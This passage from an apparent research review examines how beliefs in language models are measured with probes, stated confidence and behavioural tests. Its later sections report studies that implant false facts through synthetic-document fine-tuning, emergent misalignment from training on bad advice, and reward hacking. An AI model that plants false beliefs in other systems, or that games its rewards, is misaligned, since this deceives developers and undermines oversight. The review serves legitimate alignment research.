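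The low correlation for stated confidence may reflect how the researchers asked for it. When they requested a number from 0 to 100, the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, which left little variation to correlate with other measures. In another version, a model could pass for 0 points, or answer and gain 1 point if right or lose 2 if wrong. Answering has a positive expected score if the model's credence in its answer is above two-thirds, yet models that had stated 90 or more passed 26.8% of the time. The correlations between the different ways of asking ranged from −0.07 to 0.25.

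Stated confidence isn't necessarily arbitrary, though. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that activations at a single point in the text explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10%. Reported probabilities also predicted decisions well in the much more capable models that Smolin and Wilder tested.

Measures can also move in different directions during a conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) simulated a user who asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, agreed with it, or offered it a right or wrong answer. The model's stated confidence fell as the user kept talking, even when its accuracy didn't. But the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose. The output of a probe that Tran had trained on first answers also rose on 79 of the 80 different questions where the model repeated a mistake.

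If an answer is still wrong, a measure of truth shouldn't rise, but a measure of belief might, because the model could become more confident in its mistake. In that case, the fall in its stated confidence is misleading. However, the probe result is hard to generalise because it held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B but not for four other models.

Tran also asked the model whether its own answer was true. The probability it gave to "true" hardly changed in most conversations, but when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, it dropped by 0.85 on average. The drop is consistent with the model repeating the user's answer without believing it.

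### Beliefs and moves in the grid world

None of these comparisons tests whether an agent acts on the belief a probe detects. Okcu and colleagues tried to test this on 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b in the locked-door world. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs, inferred its goals from its moves, and calculated whether each move made sense given both.

This world has 142 possible states, each consisting of the agent's position, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Okcu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of these three parts. For each state, they multiplied the probes' probabilities, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. They did this for two versions of each decision. In one, they forced the model to move without reasoning and took the activations from the last three tokens of the prompt. In the other, they let the model reason first and took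 the activations from the last three tokens before its move.

To infer what the agent wanted, they gave each state s a value g(s), calculated from the activations associated with it. They assumed that the agent tends to choose moves that lead to more valuable states:

Pr(a | s) = e^(g(T(s, a))) / Σ e^(g(T(s, b)))

Here T(s, a) is the state that move a leads to, and the sum runs over all four moves b. If two moves lead to states whose values differ by 1, the agent is about 2.7 times as likely to choose the move to the higher-valued state. The researchers looked for the state values that made the agent's actual moves most probable.

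The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move minus the expected value of the move the agent made:

R = max_b Σ q(s) · g(T(s, b)) − Σ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

where q(s) is the probability that the probes give to state s. Suppose the probes put the probability that the door is open at 0.9. Going through the door is worth 3 if it is open and 0 if it is locked, while going for the key is worth 1 either way. Trying the door has an expected value of 2.7, so an agent that goes for the key has a gap of 1.7.

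Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much an agent could gain by knowing the true state before moving. In the example, an agent that knew the state would go through the door if it was open and fetch the key if it wasn't, which is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 on average. Knowing the state is therefore worth 0.1. Adding this to the gap gives the total expected regret, 1.8. The table shows the average results for all decisions and for the 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training. Entropy measures how spread out the decoded belief is over the possible states.

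| | All, before reasoning | All, after reasoning | Unseen states, before | Unseen states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The agent's moves matched its decoded beliefs more closely after it reasoned, even though those beliefs were less certain. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an agent act more consistently with its beliefs without giving it a sharper picture of its surroundings.

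### How much the smaller gap shows

A less certain belief can reduce the gap by itself. Suppose the agent in the example goes for the key twice, once when the probes give a probability of 0.9 that the door is open and once when they give 0.1. The gaps are 1.7 and 0, which average 0.85. If the probes instead gave 0.5 both times, the gap would be 0.5 each time, even with the same moves and values. The average value of knowing the state would rise from 0.15 to 0.5, and the total regret would stay at 1.0.

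The grid-world results partly fit this pattern. Across all decisions, a rise in the value of knowing the state offset half of the fall in the gap. In the unseen states, it offset three-quarters of the fall, and total regret, which blurring alone need not reduce, fell by only about 4%.

The inferred values are a bigger problem because they often fail to predict the agent's moves. On states left out of the fitting, they predicted 29.2% of moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing among four moves would get 25%. Before reasoning, the agent chose some directions much more often than others, so always predicting its most common move might have beaten 29.2%. When the agent makes a move that scores poorly under the inferred values, those values often misrepresent the agent's goals. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted against its beliefs.

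The activations contained useful information about the grid. In a separate test with a four-room grid, the same method predicted the best moves 96.0% of the time but predicted the agent's actual moves only 45.4% of the time. The agent may have chosen erratically, or it may have followed a habit, such as favouring one direction, that a value for each state can't represent well.

The gaps before and after reasoning are also hard to compare because Okcu and colleagues fitted one set of values to the moves before reasoning and another to the moves after it. The gap tends to be smaller when the values fit the moves better, as they did after reasoning. It also has no fixed unit, since doubling every value would double the gap. The gap fell in every group of decisions they examined and for several settings of the value model, so the direction of the result is fairly stable. To interpret the size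 of the fall, they could calculate the gap for randomly chosen moves under the same beliefs and values. If reasoning reduced that gap just as much, the agent's choices wouldn't have become more consistent.

It is also unclear whether the agent itself became less certain. The door probe's accuracy on unseen states fell from 100% before reasoning to 88.6% after, but the probe read only the last three tokens. After reasoning, those tokens may have mainly represented the chosen move, while the model could still attend to the grid earlier in its context.

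### What the agent said about the grid

Okcu and colleagues left the agent's verbal reports out of the gap because they had collected them in separate runs. They compared reports and probes directly in only 15 states, asking whether each neighbouring cell was blocked. The reports were always right, while the probes were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction and on whether the agent had reasoned. With no false reports, this comparison can't show whether a probe would give the same wrong answer as the agent.

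In three cases, the agent correctly reported that a cell was blocked but moved towards it anyway. Okcu and colleagues selected these cases because they were failures, so the cases don't show how common such conflicts are. They also asked the agent six questions about the grid while it was reasoning and tracked which move it favoured. The favoured move changed 682 times, and at least one answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those changes. But an agent can change its plan without changing its beliefs about where the walls are, for instance when it notices a shorter route.

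*Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite kind of failure in agents in simulated households. An agent might see a knife on a countertop and then reason that it still needed to find one. Wang and colleagues interrupted such agents with yes-or-no questions and compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no", after subtracting its preference for either answer when it had no history. The agents' answers were typically wrong even after they had seen the evidence, so here the stated belief was consistent with the mistaken action.

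Wang and colleagues checked their questions by comparing the agent's answers in 100 cases with what it wrote in its next thought. The answers matched 96% of thoughts that implied "no" and 92% of those that implied "yes". They call their method probing, but it doesn't use a classifier on activations. The same model writes both the answers and the thoughts from nearly the same context, so the agreement is closer to reliability than to convergent validity. Still, it shows that asking the agent immediately before an action can be a good guide to the reasoning behind that action.

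### Putting decoded beliefs to work

A stricter test is to calculate what an agent should do if it holds the belief a probe detects, then compare that with what it does. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to models that recommend flights. In each of five rounds, a model sees three flights, recommends one, and learns which the user preferred. It has to work out how much the user cares about price, duration, departure time and number of stops.

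The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B, one further trained to copy the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other further trained on the user's actual choices. The Bayesian version agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, and the other version 69%. Probes also recovered the ideal assistant's beliefs about the user more accurately from the Bayesian version. The two measures therefore rank the models in the same order, but two models provide only one comparison.

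Comparing individual cases gives many more data points, and on these the measures didn't agree. A larger error in a model's decoded beliefs didn't predict a larger error in the probabilities it gave to the flights. Tsvilodub and colleagues tried two other approaches to find out whether the models used these beliefs at all.

The researchers edited each model's activations to give it a particular belief about the user, then checked whether the model changed its recommendation when the new belief required it and kept it otherwise. The Bayesian version scored 0.77 and the other version 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Random edits of the same size had almost no effect on the Bayesian version's answers. The successful edits covered 33 tokens and eight layers, because changing a single token at a single layer had no effect.

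Second, they fed the decoded beliefs into the ideal assistant's formula for choosing a flight. For the Bayesian version, the resulting choices matched the ideal assistant's 86% of the time, close to the 84% for the model's own choices. For the other version, they matched 78% of the time, compared with 69% for the model's own choices, so that model seems to have had information about the user that it didn't fully use. This is better evidence than the grid-world gap, partly because the researchers knew the goal the models had been trained on and didn't have to infer it from their moves. But both models were fine-tuned for this task, so the result may not apply to an ordinary agent.

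### Crossing several concepts with two methods

Most of these studies measure one thing by several methods. Campbell and Fiske warned that such designs can hide how weak a measurement is, because they can't show whether a measure is specific to its target. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) used a fuller design, with four concepts and two methods. They trained probes for how happy, interested, focused and impulsive a model seemed, and asked the model to rate itself on each from 0 to 9. They did this throughout 100 ten-turn conversations with each of eight models. The ratings are self-descriptions, not beliefs about the world, but the design would work equally well for beliefs.

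The ratings weren't very specific to their concepts. Out of four probes, the rating best matched the probe for its own concept in 9 of the 32 combinations of model and concept, while chance would give 8. A more sensitive test found that ratings matched their own probes slightly better than chance would predict. Ratings of different concepts had an average correlation of 0.23, while the corresponding probe scores had a correlation of −0.10 before the question and about zero after it. The ratings therefore probably rose and fell together partly because of how the model used the scale.

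Martorell and Bianchi also found that asking a question changed what they were trying to measure. A rating question typically moved the probe score by about three standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the model's last reply. Where ratings and probes were clearly related, the probes explained 2.0% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. By then the model was about to write its rating, so the two measures were no longer very independent. When the researchers edited the activations along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of the 32 combinations, so the ratings weren't simply random.

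Researchers comparing a probe with the model's answers about a door should therefore read the probe before asking the question. They should also ask an unrelated question in a separate run, to find out how much asking any question changes the probe's reading.

### A worked matrix for two beliefs

Researchers have already used multitrait-multimethod matrices to study language models, but the methods they compared were fairly similar. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two personality questionnaires, and Contreras compared a new questionnaire with an established one. A matrix for belief could include methods that differ much more, such as behavioural tests, output embeddings and probes.

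Suppose researchers make several hundred grids and decide at random, in each one, whether the door is open and whether the key is in the left half. For each grid, they ask the agent how probable each proposition is. They also ask it to write a short explanation about each proposition, and use embeddings to score whether that explanation is closer to typical text for or against the proposition. They then record a probe's output for each proposition. The correlations in this table are invented.

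| | Answer: door | Answer: key | Embedding: door | Embedding: key | Probe: door | Probe: key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: door | .85 | | | | | |
| Answer: key | .30 | .84 | | | | |
| Embedding: door | .50 | .35 | .92 | | | |
| Embedding: key | .33 | .48 | .72 | .91 | | |
| Probe: door | .60 | .15 | .35 | .25 | .95 | |
| Probe: key | .14 | .58 | .24 | .33 | .20 | .94 |

The answers and probes converge well, with correlations of .60 for the door and .58 for the key. These are much higher than the correlations between an answer about one proposition and a probe for the other (.15 and .14), and also higher than those between the two propositions within either method (.30 for answers and .20 for probes).

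The embedding scores correlate with the answers at .50 and .48, but the scores for the door and the key correlate more strongly with each other, at .72, even though the researchers set the door and the key independently. Most of what the embeddings measure must therefore be common to both explanations, such as their length or how cautiously the agent writes. The answers seem to share a little of this, because an answer about one proposition correlates at about .34 with the embedding score for the other.

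If researchers had measured only the door, they would have found three positive correlations (.35, .50 and .60) and could have wrongly concluded that all three methods measure the same belief with different amounts of noise.

Noise reduces correlations. A standard correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. For answers and probes about the door, this gives .60 / √(.85 × .95), or about .67. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, recommend estimating the correlations from several indicators of each combination of trait and method, which also allows statistical tests of the differences. For the door, the indicators could be several wordings of the question and several probes trained on different examples. Two propositions give only one correlation per method, so the researchers would also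 need a third to check whether the pattern of correlations is the same for every method.

Even perfect correlations between the methods might not show that they measure belief. If the agent usually reads the grid correctly, any measure that tracks the grid will usually agree with the agent's answers. For example, if the answers are right 95% of the time and the probe is right 90% of the time, they will agree about 86% of the time even if their mistakes are unrelated (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). The researchers should make some grids misleading or hard to read and calculate the correlations separately for open and locked doors. Among the locked doors, a belief probe should give a higher probability of "open" when the agent mistakenly thinks the door is open.

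It can also be unclear whether a difference between methods is an error. Campbell and Fiske noted that one researcher's unwanted response habit may be the trait another wants to study, and Marsh and colleagues recommend treating both sides of the matrix as potentially meaningful. If an agent is always more confident when it answers questions than when it moves, its answers may exaggerate its confidence. Or, if beliefs can be fragmented, the agent may believe slightly different things in the two settings.

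No published study appears to apply output embeddings, probes and behavioural tests to the same propositions. Ghosh and colleagues come fairly close: they compared probes and stated confidence with how much repeated answers differed in meaning. But they measured only the model's confidence in its answer, so they couldn't calculate the correlations between different propositions that revealed the problem with the embedding scores in the invented matrix.

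## Belief-change experiments that use both probes and behaviour

In a belief-change experiment, researchers choose the claim a model should come to believe, so they know which measurements should change. If a probe and a behavioural test both measure belief, both should show a change on that claim and little change on unrelated ones. Several recent studies have used both kinds of measurement, mostly on beliefs that the researchers tried to create by further training.

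### Implanting a false fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on generated documents that all presuppose a chosen claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. A language model then wrote documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook chapters. The researchers trained Llama to predict the text of 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, much as in pretraining.

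Slocum and colleagues compared this with two other ways of implanting a fact. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive sets of instructions that asserted the fact, and kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected weights so that the model links a subject to something new.

The facts also differed in plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's training data ended, so nothing in the data contradicted them. Others concerned recent events that the data covered. "Subtle" facts were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" facts contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

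### Tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge from ordinary training. They tested three aspects of it.

The first is generality, or whether the model uses the false fact when the prompt doesn't mention it. They asked the model that had learned about hot ovens to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast its ovens wear out. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one.

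The second is robustness, which they tested by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a passage that asserted the fact, and had another model argue against the fact for four turns.

The third is whether the model represents the fact the way it represents genuine knowledge. They trained a truth probe on ordinary questions, and counted an implant as successful only if the probe rated the false fact true and the original fact false. A stricter test used what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 subjects, and tested them on the remaining one. An implanted falsehood passed if the probe classified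 it as true.

| Test | Prompting | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in distant tasks | Mostly passed | Mostly failed | Mostly passed |
| Challenge and scrutiny | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Passed, except for some egregious facts |
| Standard truth probe | Passed, except for egregious facts | Mostly failed | Passed, except for the most egregious facts |
| Adversarial probe | Mostly failed | Mostly failed | Passed for all events after the training data ended and three of five before |

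Plausibility strongly predicted how well the model adopted a fact. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions accounted for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model's own rating of a fact's plausibility was a weaker predictor. Success with the most plausible facts is somewhat overstated, though, because the unmodified model already tended to accept some of them. Real events after its training data ended, such as the fall of the Assad regime, were often surprising, so a false version in which nothing happened seemed more likely.

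### Where the tests disagree

The prompted model passed the generality test and the standard probe but failed when challenged. Slocum and colleagues conclude that it never believed the fact. They also instructed a model to pretend that a fact was true. The model that was pretending did well on direct questions but poorly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, as expected of pretence.

But the challenge also gives a prompted model an instruction that conflicts with its earlier one, and a model that follows instructions will follow the new one whatever it believes. A fine-tuned model has no earlier instruction to abandon, so some of the difference in robustness may depend on whether the claim is in the prompt or the weights. The debate is a better comparison because it relies on argument, and prompted models often gave up the claim there too.

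The standard probe's result for prompting is a problem for using probes to measure belief. If a model drops a claim when questioned, a high probe score for that claim may reflect only what the current text presents as true. Schouten and colleagues found something similar when they gave a model premises.

Two behavioural tests can also give conflicting results for the same model. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. Greater diversity hardly affected the model's answers to direct questions, but made it use the fact much more in distant tasks. Answers to direct questions are therefore a poor measure of how well a model has connected a fact to the rest of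 what it knows.

Testing whether a model uses a belief in distantly related contexts can mislead, because narrow training can make the model bring up the subject everywhere. One model, trained on false claims about the drug Relyvrio, mentioned it when asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. To reduce this effect, Slocum and colleagues mixed web pages into the training data and began each synthetic document with a tag that the model saw but was not trained to produce.

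The adversarial probes show that a model represents most implanted falsehoods differently from truths, but this does not necessarily mean that the model disbelieves them. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes, they found that it responded partly to how normal or hypothetical a text seemed. Their synthetic documents used words expressing surprise more often than web pages do, so the probe may have picked up the documents' style. The implanted true facts were meant to control for this. Without them, the probes detected more of the false events from before the training data ended, so the probes may partly be detecting signs of implantation.

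Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a difference in behaviour that an internal measure did not detect. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a tag before each document, so that the model would treat any new claim in the tag as something it already knew. On simple questions about new claims, the share of answers that asserted the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% to 86%.

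Sutradhar and Roger then used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations at a middle layer into the words they make more likely, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. For a false claim in the tag, these words appeared about as weakly as for a fact implanted with synthetic documents, and far more weakly than in the original model. But when users pushed back, the model gave up claims in the tag more readily than the other models gave up implanted facts. The measurement covers only particular words, and the lens was fitted to the original model, so it could miss disbelief that the model represents differently after training.

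They also rewarded some models for asserting a claim without mentioning the tag, which is nearly the same as their test for belief. They warn that this makes high scores harder to trust, because a model could learn to stop mentioning the tag without believing the claim any more than before.

### Playing Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin will assert things Darwin believed that scientists have since rejected. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether such a role changes what the model believes or only what it writes. They used 15 personas, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Renaissance adviser. For each, they compared false statements the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

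They gave Llama 3.3 70B the personas in several ways. Persona fine-tuning trained it on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training first trained it to prefer answers in character to its usual ones, then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, here bad medical advice, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

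They rescaled the truth probe's scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. The lift is how far the scores of false statements rose on this scale. To test behaviour, they put a claim in the model's previous reply, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

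| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning came last on every measure, even though the model identified itself as the character in 98% of answers to questions about its identity. It often took back a claim while still speaking as the character. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model learned to play a role without adopting the role's beliefs.

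The other two kinds of training are harder to rank because the probe lift was more than twice as large for emergent misalignment, but the model with character training defended its claims slightly more often. This would be a clear disagreement if both measures tracked belief accurately and the comparison were fair.

### Different statements and different layers

The comparison is not fair, because the two figures for emergent misalignment come from different sets of statements. The lift of 0.28 is an average for two categories, denial of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, while the 56% covers 13 categories, including ordinary facts about geography. The lifts that Sturgeon and colleagues report for all 13 average only about 0.11.

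The figure for character training needs adjusting too. Sturgeon and colleagues measured its lift of 0.12 at layer 30, but measured emergent misalignment at layer 56, where character training scored 0.20. With these two adjustments, character training is ahead on both the probe and the defence of claims, so the two measures no longer appear to disagree.

This doesn't show that character training changed the model's beliefs more. The figure for character training is the rise in claims the persona would have believed minus the rise in claims it would have rejected, whereas the figure for emergent misalignment is a rise with nothing subtracted. The models also defended different kinds of claims, with one defending outdated science and the other defending historical lies and geographical errors. To compare them, researchers would have to test both models on the same statements at the same layer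 and calculate the figures in the same way.

The misaligned model's willingness to defend a claim is weak evidence that it believes the claim. It defended false statements at high rates in every category, including controls such as the claim that Paris is the capital of Germany. The probe lift for the controls was only 0.01. Sturgeon and colleagues describe the behaviour as a general rigidity that is not specific to misaligned content. The model also defended true statements only 35% of the time, less often than false ones. Its training on bad advice may have taught it to defend false statements whether or not it believes them.

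To check whether the amount of training also affected the comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues trained two models on 7,049 examples each. One learned from answers in the character of the mathematician Ada Lovelace, and the other from bad advice. The Lovelace model had a lift of 0.17 and defended 3% of its claims, while the misaligned model had a lift of 0.44 and defended 46%, so the amount of training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment had larger effects. Open Character Training produced a lift of 0.20, close to the Lovelace model's, but led to the defence of 62% of claims. Probe lift alone is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model will defend a claim.

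Comparing statements within one kind of model avoids some of these problems. Sturgeon and colleagues did this for the models with persona fine-tuning, comparing the probe score of each of 1,800 statements with whether the model defended it. The average correlation was 0.21. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it.

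Some of that agreement could arise because plausible statements score well on both measures. When the researchers instead used the change in each statement's score during training, the correlation was still 0.15, which is weak evidence of convergent validity. For the misaligned model, the corresponding correlation within categories was about zero.

### When the truth direction rotates

A probe trained before fine-tuning may not work well afterwards, because fine-tuning can change where a model represents truth as well as which claims it represents as true. Sturgeon and colleagues trained new probes on the fine-tuned models and compared their directions with those of the original probes. At layer 56, the cosine similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning, 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for character training.

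Suppose a model has two activations. Before training, false statements average (0, 0) and true ones average (1, 0). After training, false statements still average (0, 0), but true ones average (0.6, 0.8), so the truth direction has turned and the cosine between old and new is 0.6. A claim about the aether has moved from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0). Three reasonable methods give three answers:

- The original probe and scale give a score of 0.3.
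- A new probe, which measures along (0.6, 0.8), gives 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.
- The original direction, rescaled so that true statements in the altered model average 1, gives 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

The choice of method greatly affects the real results. For character training at layer 56, these methods give 0.04, 0.20 and 0.39 respectively. For the two categories with the largest effects of emergent misalignment, a new probe gives 0.28 on average and the original probe and scale give 0.52. The evidence that emergent misalignment moved those claims towards "true" therefore doesn't depend on retraining the probe. The size of the effect of character training is much less certain.

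A new probe might also detect whether the persona would agree with a statement. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues removed the direction that best separated claims the persona would believe from those it would reject. The effect of character training was still 61% of its original size, so most of it does not come from that one direction. Other directions could still carry a similar signal.

If the best probe changes direction after training, the model's beliefs have not necessarily changed. The direction would also change if training altered how the model represents every sentence without changing its beliefs. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the original probe still separates true from false statements that the training should not have affected. If it doesn't, a lower score for a particular claim may be due to the probe failing rather than a change of belief.

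### How far an implanted belief spreads

If a model adopts a new belief, some of its related beliefs should change too. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test this in two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The implanted claims were false instructions for baking cakes, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the idea that the result of a calculation depends on where it is done. For each, the study probed 20 claims that the new belief should make more likely, their negations, and 20 unrelated controls. The table shows the average probe output before and after training.

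| Model and implanted claim | Target claim | Related claims | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, cakes | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| 3B, planet | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| 3B, mathematics | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
| 8B, cakes | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| 8B, planet | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| 8B, mathematics | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

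The smaller model's belief in related claims rose in all three cases, but its controls changed as well. The larger model's controls were more stable, but only the claim about mathematics clearly affected its related beliefs. Without the controls, the smaller model would have seemed better at drawing inferences, although some of the change may have been indiscriminate.

The larger model's results for the planet are not strong evidence that the model failed to update. Its output for the target was already 0.85, so it could not rise much. The links between claims were also loose. For example, one related claim was that schools updated their science curricula in 2025, which a new dwarf planet would make only a little more likely.

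The outputs also don't behave much like credences. The average for a set of claims and the average for their negations should add up to 1, but after training they add up to 1.25 for the claims about the planet in the smaller model and 0.80 for the claims about cakes in the larger model.

Training on false facts also made the probe worse at separating simple truths from simple falsehoods. In the larger model, the difference between the probe's average outputs for the two was 0.88 before training and between 0.67 and 0.78 afterwards. Refitting the probe didn't remove the effect. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the difference almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so training on unfamiliar kinds of text may be enough to cause the problem. A small fall in the probe's output for a related belief could then be part of a general change in its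 outputs.

The same problem could help explain why outputs that started near 0 or 1 tended to move more than those in the middle. High outputs can only rise a little, and a probe that is worse at separating truths from falsehoods gives fewer extreme outputs. But controls showed no such trend, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

Persuasion changed stated beliefs more selectively in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026). A related belief moved with the target belief, while an unimportant one stayed comparatively stable.

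### Grafting beliefs between versions of a model

Training a model on synthetic documents can even make it believe in things the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found that altered models often treated fictional or newly invented people, companies and substances as real. They call this reality drift, and suspect that it comes from training a finished assistant on documents. Developers make an assistant by giving a base model, which has only learned to continue text, a further stage of training called post-training. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant:

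θ_grafted = θ_assistant + Δ

Here θ stands for a model's weights and Δ for the change that the documents caused in the base model.

The researchers tested this on documents describing AI systems with unusual habits, such as promoting animal welfare. The documents also invented companies and other entities, which the models were meant to come to treat as real. To measure belief in an entity, they asked the models whether it was real or fictional and compared the probabilities of the two answers. They also used truth probes. The table shows average results for Qwen3-14B, on scales from 0 to 100.

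| | Unmodified | Trained as an assistant | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the documents' entities | 25 | 95 | 98 |
| Gap between real and invented entities, from answers | 87 | 31 | 70 |
| Gap between real and invented entities, from probes | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| Display of the intended habit | 25 | 61 | 54 |

Direct training did more damage than grafting on both measures, but the type of damage differed between the answers and the probes. In their answers, the models became more willing to accept fiction. The unmodified model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 55% for the assistant trained directly on the documents. In the probe results, the main change was a loss of confidence in real entities, whose average fell from 76% to 67% with grafting and to 60% with direct training. The probes' average for invented entities rose only slightly,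 from 45% to 48% with grafting and to 50% with direct training.

The probes may be the less accurate measure, since even in the unmodified model they separated real from invented entities much less well than the model's answers did. Nutter and colleagues also found that the probes became less accurate after training. Probes from the unmodified model separated statements about real and fictional entities with an AUROC of 0.84 on that model, but only 0.65 on the assistant trained directly on the documents and 0.75 on the grafted model.

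Belief in the entities was also a poor guide to behaviour. In Llama 3.3 70B, direct training and grafting produced nearly the same belief scores (95 and 98) but very different scores for the intended habit (75 and 43). Both measurements can be right, because a model can believe that a company exists without adopting the habits its documents describe. To show that a belief causes a habit, a researcher needs to measure a belief more closely connected to that habit.

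Nutter and colleagues also implanted five false facts. Direct training produced somewhat stronger belief than grafting, so they compared the grafted models with directly trained models from an earlier stage of training, when belief was about as strong. The gap between real and invented entities was 87 before any training, 80 in the grafted models and 60 in the directly trained ones. Stronger belief therefore does not fully explain the damage from direct training. Putting a tag in front of each document, as Slocum and colleagues did, also removed much of the reality drift, but it made the models display the intended habits less.

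### Beliefs that appear in answers but not in tasks

Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts influenced practical tasks, but other researchers have had less success. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. This changed the sentiment of the models' answers to directly related questions, but not the sentiment of their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour in downstream tasks. Training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect the models' results on a downstream task that measured gender bias.

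One possible reason for the difference is that Slocum and colleagues often used facts that determined what to do. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F has to put that temperature in a recipe to give what it believes is a correct recipe. A fact about factory farming changes an agent's choices only if the agent cares about the consequences. Political conversations, by contrast, may teach preferences as well as beliefs.

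A similar gap appeared with beliefs about what an agent will gain. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach models that training rewards certain behaviours, then tested whether those behaviours became more common. In early experiments, models reliably stated the new belief when asked directly but often failed to bring it up in later tasks. If a model doesn't consider the belief during a task, unchanged behaviour is poor evidence that it doesn't seek reward.

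*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. Jose and Stastny first trained models on documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then described reward hacking favourably and approved more of their own reward-hacking outputs. But they still became broadly misaligned when further training taught them to hack rewards. Telling them during that training that the hacking was acceptable prevented the misalignment.

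Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents steer later learning predictably when they add a new association, but have unpredictable effects when they are meant to override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad agent. This resembles the difficulty of implanting egregious facts, but Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims, whereas whether reward hacking is acceptable is a question of norms.

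## What a changed score shows about a changed belief

Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.3 that a door is open. It then reads a maintenance log, talks with another agent for twenty turns, and gives a probability of 0.7. The log may have changed what the agent believes. But the number could also have risen by chance, or because the agent now interprets the question differently, uses the scale differently, or has started playing a role. Each of these explanations needs its own control, so researchers have to plan the controls before the experiment starts.

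### Controls for the rival explanations

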